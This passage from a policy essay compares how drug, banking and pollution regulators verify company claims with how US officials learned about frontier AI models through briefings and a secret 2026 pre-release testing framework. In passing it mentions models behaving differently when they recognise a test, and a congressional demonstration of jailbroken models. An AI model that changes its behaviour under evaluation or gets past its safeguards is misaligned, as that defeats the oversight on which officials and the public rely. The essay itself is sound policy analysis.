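The journal articles covered 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The share was 51% in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues calculated that the drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

The study does not establish who kept the missing trials from being published. Journals may have rejected the negative results, or researchers may not have bothered to write them up. It does show that a regulator can see through selective reporting that misleads almost everyone else, as the FDA did with the 36 disappointing trials.

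The FDA approved all 12 drugs anyway. It generally looked for two convincing positive trials, and further failures did not necessarily count against a drug. Better data would not have settled whether that standard was sensible, which is a medical question. Patients also did not learn what the FDA knew. In 2007, Congress passed a law that required companies to register more trials publicly and post many of their results.

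### Bank capital and the banks' own models

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The Basel rules, which an international committee of supervisors writes and governments put into law, require more capital for riskier loans. Under the simpler version of the rules, the regulator sets the risk of each type of loan. The Basel II reform, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate the risk with their own models instead. A bank must get its supervisor's approval for a model, document how it works and report its estimates. The supervisor can inspect the model and compare its predictions with the defaults that follow.

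A bank that underestimates risk saves money because it can hold less capital. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies that each have a 1.5% chance of defaulting within a year. Under the original Basel II formula, with its standard assumptions about the size of losses and the length of loans, the bank needs about €8.4 million of capital. If the bank's model puts the chance of default at 1%, the bank needs about €7.4 million.

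Once the supervisor had approved the bank's model, the formula turned the bank's estimate directly into a capital requirement. This put the supervisor in a similar position to the official who promises to act on whatever a developer recommends. The theory predicts that the estimates will be biased in the bank's favour, and in Germany they were.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses records of individual loans. German banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a single bank would have some loans under its own model and others under the regulator's fixed weights. Comparing the two kinds of loan within the same bank rules out the explanation that banks with models were simply worse lenders.

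In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed weights, yet needed less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that lending staff knew about the risk the models left out.

The underreporting could have been innocent, because the period included the financial crisis and any model built on calmer years would have predicted too few defaults. But it was worse at banks that stood to gain more from it, which should not be true of an honest error. The interest rates also suggest that the error was not honest.

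Supervisors responded by checking the models more closely and limiting how far they could lower banks' capital requirements. The European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks in a review that ended in 2021, and its corrections added about €275 billion to the risk-weighted assets used to set those banks' capital requirements. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could not bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The committee also stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses after default for loans to large companies and other banks.

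The 72.5% floor makes understating risk less profitable for every bank, so a supervisor doesn't have to discover which ones are doing it. It also penalises a bank whose loans really are as safe as it reports.

### Who pays the auditor

A regulator that can't check every company often asks for an independent audit, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the company does neither.

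Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Economists worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system, in which the regulator picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated some of these auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

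Under the old system, many auditors had reported figures just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most.

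The trial tested all these changes together, so its results don't show how well random assignment would work without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements without random assignment. But it gives unusually strong evidence that the old auditors could measure pollution well, because many of the same firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their client. The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to punish, since plant owners have little reason to fear an accurate report if nobody will act on it.

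### Comparing these regulators with an AI regulator

| Power | FAA | FDA | Bank supervisors | Gujarat's pollution regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Can demand it, but company employees review much of it | Receives patient data from the trials behind an application | Can demand loan records and model documents | Receives auditors' readings |
| Inspection | Factories, records and flight tests | Trial sites and drug factories | Bank offices and models | Plants |
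| Penalties | Fines, refusal of a certificate, grounding | Refusal or withdrawal of approval, disqualification of researchers | Extra capital, withdrawal of a model's approval | Orders to close a plant |
| Reanalysis | Of work it does not delegate | Routine for major trials | Predicted against actual defaults | Repeat measurements, in the trial |
| Agreed measures | Failures per flight hour | Outcomes fixed before the trial | Defaults and capital ratios | Pollution against a legal limit |

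AI regulators have the most trouble with measurement. Behn and colleagues could show that banks had underestimated their risk because defaults are recorded, so a prediction of 1% is wrong if 2% of borrowers fail to repay. Nobody has an equivalent count for a model's ability to help an attacker break into a power grid. Testers can set a model hacking exercises, but its score depends on the tools it has and how hard the testers try, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Two competent, honest evaluators could therefore reach very different results for the same model.

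The older industries' measures are less solid than they look, so the contrast with AI is easy to exaggerate. No known studies supported the FAA's guidance on pilots' reactions. The FDA has no universal measure of whether a medicine works, and instead holds each company to the outcome the company named before the trial. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to state in advance which test it will run, what tools the model will have and what score would count as dangerous. This would stop the developer from choosing the test after seeing the scores, though it would not prove that the test was good.

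Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat would also be useful for AI, even if experts disagree about what a test score means. An evaluator can rerun a developer's test on the same model to check whether the developer reported the score honestly. A government could choose the outside evaluator even if the developer pays for the evaluation.

The 72.5% floor would be harder to copy. It works because regulators can compare the bank's private measure with a crude public one. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably the amount of computing power used to train a model. Barnett's estimates of falling training costs imply that a fixed amount of computing power can train a more capable model each year, so regulators would have to constantly revise a floor based on it.

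Speed is a more serious problem. An applicant has five years to get a new airliner approved, and a bank supervisor can check a one-year default forecast after a year, while the bank is still making much the same kind of loan. An AI developer may have replaced its model by then. Boeing made one major change to MCAS a year before certification, and the safety documents still didn't reflect it. Documents for Kwon and Casper's hypothetical internal model, which its developer retrains every day, would always be out of date. If developers had to report every change, officials would receive more reports than they could read, so the law would have to define which changes to report. Boeing described a new system as an addition to an old one, which suggests how companies would argue about that definition.

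These regulators also know which companies to ask for information. An aircraft maker or drug company has to apply before it can sell its product, and a bank needs a licence to operate. Regulators learn about the product or bank from the application, and the company has a strong reason to answer their questions because it cannot sell or operate until they are satisfied. An AI developer usually needs no such approval to use a new model only inside the company.

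## What officials learn from company briefings

Because officials have no licence applications to read, they have often learned about frontier models by meeting the developers. In a *briefing*, the developer chooses what to present to officials, even if it answers their questions honestly and at length.

Officials have more control over other sources than over company briefings. When witnesses testify under oath, legislators choose the questions, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. A law that requires a company to report specifies what the report must contain. Officials who test a model themselves choose the tasks and see the failures as well as the successes.

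On the evening of 15 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to about 60 members of the House at a private dinner, which the public knows about mostly from anecdotes. The next day, he appeared at a public Senate hearing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that GPT-4, the company's newest model, refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's rules disallowed. Altman chose what to put in that statement, as he would for a briefing, but senators could question him about it in public, and anyone could try GPT-4, which was already on sale.

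### Private meetings in spring 2023

Altman sought out politicians more eagerly than most technology executives. By early June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He previewed GPT-4 to some of them at an off-the-record breakfast in January, before OpenAI released it in March.

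The dinner on 15 May was less informative about the future. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican, hosted it at the Capitol. Altman answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours, at one point asking it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu. One guest told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that members were "riveted". Members who had never used ChatGPT no doubt learned something, but it was already available to the public for free.

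The White House held a closed meeting on 4 May 2023, where Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. President Biden dropped in and told the executives "I hope you can educate us" about what was most needed to protect society, MeriTalk reported. The official account from The White House (2023) lists no independent researchers, unions or civil rights groups among the participants. The two sides discussed transparency, how to evaluate AI systems, and security against attackers. But the account mostly covers what the government told the companies, and it doesn't mention the executives disclosing anything about unreleased models.

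Agreement among the four executives also would not have amounted to four separate opinions, because their companies were less independent of one another than they looked. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had backed Anthropic. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Times that Microsoft and OpenAI had coordinated their messages before the meeting.

Critics worried about how much lawmakers were relying on Altman. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told the Times, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder." She pointed out that the licensing and testing rules he proposed could favour established companies like OpenAI.

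### The Senate's briefings and forums

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer arranged three closed briefings for all senators that summer, and government officials and researchers, rather than companies, gave at least two of them. On 11 July, defence and intelligence officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, gave a classified briefing on AI and national security (summarised in Akin, *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings*, 2023). About 70 senators attended, and Schumer called it a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily. On 26 July, senators heard about the future of AI from a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, the head of the National Science Foundation and an official from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

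These speakers had no AI products to sell, though some may have wanted bigger budgets. They presumably knew less than the developers about which models were in training. Schumer could therefore choose between speakers with less commercial interest and those who knew more of the relevant facts, and in the autumn he brought in the companies.

Schumer and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The first had 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, and civil rights and labour leaders. More than 65 senators came, but they were not allowed to ask questions (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023)). Each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, then Schumer and Senator Mike Rounds led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023)).

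The first forum was partly a briefing, because the guests Schumer chose decided for themselves what to say. Attendees said that Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt talked about threats to human existence, Zuckerberg about whether companies should publish their models, and Gates about feeding the hungry. Miller's list of the main topics also includes elections, jobs, privacy and national security, but not what the companies' next models would be able to do.

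Schumer asked everyone present whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and reported that they all raised a hand. In the cheap talk model, the listener learns almost nothing from this, because companies could agree to it whether they wanted strict rules or weak ones. Senators would have learned more from a disagreement. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that some other companies favoured, which at least showed that the industry was divided.

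Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that a forum was no substitute for a hearing, where senators can ask hard questions and some witnesses testify under oath. She also asked why the organisers had barred the press. Senator Josh Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the guests' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public.

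Schumer's defence was that hearings built around senators' questions would not work for a subject this complex. He wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen" (quoted in VentureBeat). The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) reports other defences. Senator Ted Cruz thought senators should hear from everybody and make up their own minds. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was holding his own public hearings on AI, said he would learn from any source willing to share facts.

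Rounds argued that the guests competed with one another and held different views. But as with Alder and Birch, competition would not reveal a problem that all the guests shared or a model that only one of them knew about.

Schumer's defence is reasonable if senators mainly needed a basic education in AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis said she had expected little and learned a lot. The defence is weaker if senators wanted to find out what the companies would rather not discuss, because questions are more important than speeches for that purpose.

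Private meetings can still reveal who believes what. At the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", Schumer asked the 17 participants for their estimates of the chance that AI would lead to catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that those who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. People who think AI is harmless may be more willing to invest in it, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was insincere. But the senators could not have seen the pattern if they had heard only from investors.

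Later forums were often more balanced than the first, where about 60% of the guests were public figures from high-profile technology companies. The last forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced. Only three of its 21 guests came from civil liberties groups or unions, and many of the industry guests asked the government to make "big bets" on AI.

### What went into the July 2023 commitments

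On 21 July 2023, while the Senate was still holding its summer briefings, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments covering safety, security and openness. Several of the ideas had come up in meetings and hearings that spring.

At the end of April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives privately at a security conference in San Francisco. According to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*, she asked them to consider watermarking AI-generated content so that people can identify it, to be more open about training data, and to share more of their safety practices. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that at the Senate hearing in May, Altman called for internal and external testing before release, published test results, and some form of licensing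 or registration.

| Idea | Who had raised it | In the July commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing inside and outside the company | Altman, in May | Yes, for major public releases |
| Publishing safety test results | Altman, in May | Yes, for significant public releases |
| Watermarking | Neuberger, in April | Yes, for audio and visual content |
| Sharing safety practices | Neuberger, in April | Yes |
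| Security against attackers | Both sides, on 4 May | Yes, including protection of unreleased models |
| Openness about training data | Neuberger, in April | No |
| Licensing or registration | Altman, in May | No |

It is unclear whether Altman persuaded the government to support testing. In its invitation to the 4 May meeting, the White House had already told the companies to make sure products were safe before releasing them, according to TechCentral (2023). OpenAI had also brought in outside testers for GPT-4 before anyone asked it to commit to doing so. The company may have persuaded officials, officials may have persuaded the company, or both may have settled on something OpenAI was already doing. The administration also consulted researchers and consumer, labour and civil rights groups in June and July, and they may have influenced the result too.

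The items missing from the agreement are easier to interpret, though still not conclusive. The agreement was voluntary, so it could contain only what the companies were willing to sign. It was never likely to include licensing, because companies can't license themselves. They could have promised to disclose their training data, but they may have refused, or the White House may have dropped the request.

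The second commitment, to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous or emerging capabilities, was the most relevant to officials trying to keep up with AI. The text posted by OpenAI sets no deadline and doesn't specify which agency should receive the information or what it must contain, which makes the commitment close to a promise to give more briefings. The commitments to test models and publish reports apply to public releases, so they would not cover a model that a company built and used only internally.

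Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, warned that technology companies "offer a lot of lip service" (Axios, *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, 2023). A White House official said that some of the commitments in the safety pledge would change what companies did.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, briefings had much faster effects. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but not to the public, so that these organisations could repair their software before other developers had similar models. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

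Anthropic briefed senior US officials and important people in industry before the model's launch, a source told Reuters, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Anthropic said it had discussed with officials what the model could do for both attackers and defenders. An Anthropic official also said the company had briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, according to Axios' *Scoop* on CISA's access to the model, which doesn't give a date for those two briefings.

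On the day of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which already had access to the model, couldn't come.

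Bessent seems to have warned the banks about Mythos before the Treasury had been able to use it. More than a week later, his department was still negotiating for access. It may have relied partly on the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, which was reportedly testing the model by late April. None of the flaws that Anthropic had described concerned a financial institution specifically, although one browser attack could have let a malicious website read data from a victim's bank.

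The warning was probably still sensible. A bank can check its defences fairly cheaply, while waiting for the Treasury's own tests could have been very expensive if Anthropic was right. Officials would need better evidence for a costly or hard-to-reverse decision, such as banning a model or buying one for the whole government.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said there was "definitely a sense of urgency" and that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic attributed the restriction to the model's capabilities, so the public got two slightly different accounts of why it was not on sale.

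### Telling an agency and giving it the model

The government was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Anthropic therefore had a reason to make itself useful to other departments. One US official complained that the company was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", according to Axios' *Scoop* on a White House meeting of 17 April.

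At that meeting, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, saw Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A Trump adviser told Axios that the meeting was partly to work out how much of what they were hearing was nonsense. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, had also asked whether the alarm was a tactic, but decided that on cybersecurity it was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026)). The US officials evidently allowed for the company's interests, much as the official in the cheap talk model does. UK AISI had tested Mythos itself and found it a "step up" from earlier models.

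About two weeks after the launch, CISA still didn't have the model. The NSA had it, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a risk. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff over the previous year or so, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access.

CISA's staff could pass on what Anthropic had told them and urge power companies and hospitals to update their software. But they could not test which of those organisations' programs Mythos could break into. Security teams often ask CISA which problems to fix first, and a general description of the model's abilities would not have helped CISA much in answering them.

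Congress also had to rely on what the companies told it. On 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. OpenAI was releasing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the briefings covered the new models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

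Separate briefings let staff compare the companies' answers. If Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in three months and OpenAI said a year, for instance, staff would know to ask why. But both companies would gain from a crackdown on Chinese copying, so their agreement on that subject would be weak evidence.

In another session that week, committee members saw what people could do with jailbroken models, whose safety restrictions users have bypassed. The demonstration covered school shootings and bombings. Representative August Pfluger found it "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles noted that most of it was "readily off the shelf". Officials can therefore become alarmed about AI from tools that are already easy to get, without learning a company's secrets.

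Federal agencies' chief information officers seem to have waited longer than the banks for a detailed briefing. Anthropic briefed them on 7 and 8 May, a month after Bessent and Powell had met the banks, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The sessions focused on defending against attacks that use models like Mythos. In mid-May, Anthropic's executives also briefed members of the House committee. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of models before release, though the timing doesn't show that the Mythos briefings caused it.

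### Why developers want to brief governments

Developers argue that governments will make worse decisions if nobody tells them what is coming. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's head of public policy, said in 2023 that the company wanted to close the knowledge gap between Silicon Valley and Washington and avoid repeating the mistakes of earlier technological revolutions. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued more specifically in April 2026 that time was short. He expected other companies to have systems like Mythos within a few months, and Chinese developers to release comparable models for anyone to download 12 to 18 months after that. If he was right, officials and companies had only that long to repair their software.

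This is a good argument for briefings, even though the people making it benefit from them. A law requiring developers to report such models could have taken years to pass. If Anthropic had waited for one, officials might have learned about these abilities from an attack. A private briefing can also include details that would help criminals if published. Engineers can use it to explain test results to officials who have never seen any.

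Clark's forecast also went beyond the model Anthropic was presenting to cover the direction of the whole industry. But officials had no way to check most of it in April. They could later see whether rival companies released similar models within the time he forecast, but they couldn't tell what Anthropic had known about its own next model when he spoke.

Officials may also not know what a company has left out when it briefs them on a finished model. A committee aide who took careful notes on 23 April would know what Anthropic had said about Mythos, but not whether it had omitted a worrying test result or a stronger model in training. The aide could ask about such omissions, but would have to think of them first.

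The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that meetings like these help ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions." They probably do, but a committee that learns from developers what to ask is likely to miss questions that developers would rather avoid. Staff at the NSA and CAISI, who had access to Mythos, could have suggested other questions.

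## Advance notice before a model is released

Anthropic briefed US officials about Mythos before announcing it in April 2026, though it was not required to. In June, the government began setting up a voluntary scheme for learning about such models ahead of time. Before the scheme's rules were ready, OpenAI told officials about a new model, let them test it, and delayed its public release by two weeks at their request.

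### Notice, access and approval

*Advance notice* means telling a government before a model's release that the model exists or that its developer plans to release it. *Pre-deployment access* means letting government staff use and test the model before release. *Approval* means the developer cannot release the model without the government's consent.

A government can have one of these without the others. In April, CISA knew about Mythos but could not test it, while the NSA had the model but no power to license it. The power to approve a product also does not guarantee understanding of it. For example, the FAA certified the 737 MAX without fully understanding MCAS.

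In practice, giving notice is hard to separate from asking permission. Suppose a developer tells officials that it will release a model on 1 June, and one of them replies that July would be better. The official hasn't refused permission, but if the developer hopes for a defence contract, or has just watched the government force a competitor's product off the market, it will probably wait until July.

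### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure.

The test is a classified benchmarking process for models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that passes a threshold on it counts as a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, being unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model as covered.

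Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose these partners, which are organisations that receive a covered frontier model before its general release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had worked in much the same way.

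The 30-day period runs back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer gave a model to its partners on 1 June and released it to the public on 1 July, the government could get access from 2 May.

The order therefore provides for notice and access. Nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but that limit applies only to section 3, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that thinks officials have mishandled its model can't sue under it.

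### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes the leaked draft, under which developers could have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to a summary by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

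BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut to 30 days a "minor win" for the technology industry. Cooksey thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same and that companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

A longer window gives testers more time, and officials more time to act on what they find. It is also worse for the developer, because rivals may catch up while it waits. But all of these figures are maximums, so a developer that gave officials the model for a single day would still comply with the order.

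### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, before Anthropic withdrew its models, and the White House had seen a preview of GPT-5.6's capabilities. In late June, ONCD and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

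On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period, The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's public announcement described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like notice, but in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, its executives described something closer to approval. They said that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback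 on it, but that they could not share details of how officials decided. They also said that the voluntary framework did not exist yet.

OpenAI went along with the arrangement but publicly objected to it. The company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

The Commerce Department's testing centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". That night, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, which it did.

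A White House official disputed the description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Yet OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). Altman also said the company had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, but did not say what they were.

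The official may have been right about the law. The order did not require permission, and OpenAI could have ignored the request. OpenAI didn't try, so it is unclear what would have happened, but a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its best products could reasonably have expected trouble. "Approval" seems the right word for the preview customers, since officials were vetting them individually. The evidence is more mixed for the general release.

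Informal approval may also make notice less reliable. A developer that only has to tell officials about a model loses little by being frank about its dangers, but once officials can delay the release, it benefits from making those dangers look manageable. It also has more reason to answer officials' questions quickly, as OpenAI's experts did in Washington, so officials may get more information, but from a more biased source.

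### What leaked of the August framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, an official said, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House officials presented the final version to staff from these and other selected companies, including Meta and Nvidia, but did not let them scan or photograph it. A month later, the companies were essentially relying on memory, sources told Axios.

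Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. One source summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". This is vaguer than the order, which refers to a threshold on a test, though the test is secret.

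During the 30-day review, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It also states that nothing in it restricts such models after their release. This gap is odd because advance notice is arguably most useful when a release can't be reversed. If officials find a serious problem in a closed model after its launch, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but the developer of an open-weight model can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

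The exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but it probably makes little difference to them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. The government could more easily have avoided losing notice from American open-weight developers, some of whom might have cooperated.

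### The case for secrecy

The order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. When Axios asked why the White House would not publish the framework, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

There are better arguments for some secrecy. If developers knew the tasks in the cyber test, they could train a model on them or adjust it to score just below the threshold. Foreign spies could learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. With a list of trusted partners, thieves would know where to look for an unreleased model, and some partners may be easier to break into than OpenAI. The order calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and these organisations often have small security teams. Developers also have ordinary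 commercial reasons to keep their customers' names private.

These arguments support hiding the test questions, the threshold and the partners' names. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the procedure, such as which office a developer should contact, how long officials have to reply, or how an organisation qualifies as a partner. The Basel formula for bank capital, for instance, is public, though the loan records that banks put into it are not.

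### The request for the documents

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued ONCD and three other bodies on 1 September, arguing that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers got them without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group narrowed its request in mid-September. But on 30 October the government refused to hand over anything, despite an agreement reached the previous month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

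The refusal came with an index that reveals a little about the scheme. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Date | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
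| 28 emails and letters to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited protects only classified information, which appears to conflict with the official's remark in August. The framework may contain classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. The draft order was the only record the government offered on the legal basis for the scheme. The documents Bot Mutiny reviewed included no court ruling on the exemptions.

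The most informative part of the index is the correspondence with AI labs, which identifies partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. It begins the day before OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, more than five weeks before the framework was finished. This supports Altman's account of officials approving individual customers and weakens the claim that the company alone decides the scope of a release, at least for previews. The letters continue until 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners after the framework was complete.

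### Who counts as a trusted partner

According to the index, the government drew its trusted partners from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence. This gives developers an advantage in the joint selection that the order describes, because officials see the organisations a developer proposes and may never think of others. They could overlook a hospital network that is not an OpenAI customer, even though it might benefit more from early access than a bank that is.

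The selection also matters commercially. Membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but companies outside the scheme have struggled to find out how it works. In August, it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from developers, check the assessments. The agencies would keep the final decision, but this check would use up some of the 30 days.

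The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is more concerned with abuse. It describes a hypothetical scenario in which officials secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the paper's point is that outsiders could not currently tell if it had.

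### Objections from smaller developers and outside groups

The three companies that commented on the draft can call officials they already know. A smaller developer with a model close to the frontier may not know whether the framework applies to it. Smaller and open-source labs also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). But excluding open-weight models could also help these labs by sparing them a review that slows the market leaders.

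In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which argued that secrecy helps the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Several senators had also written to the administration asking for information. So the companies at the August meeting apparently knew more about the government's rules than some of the legislators who oversee it.

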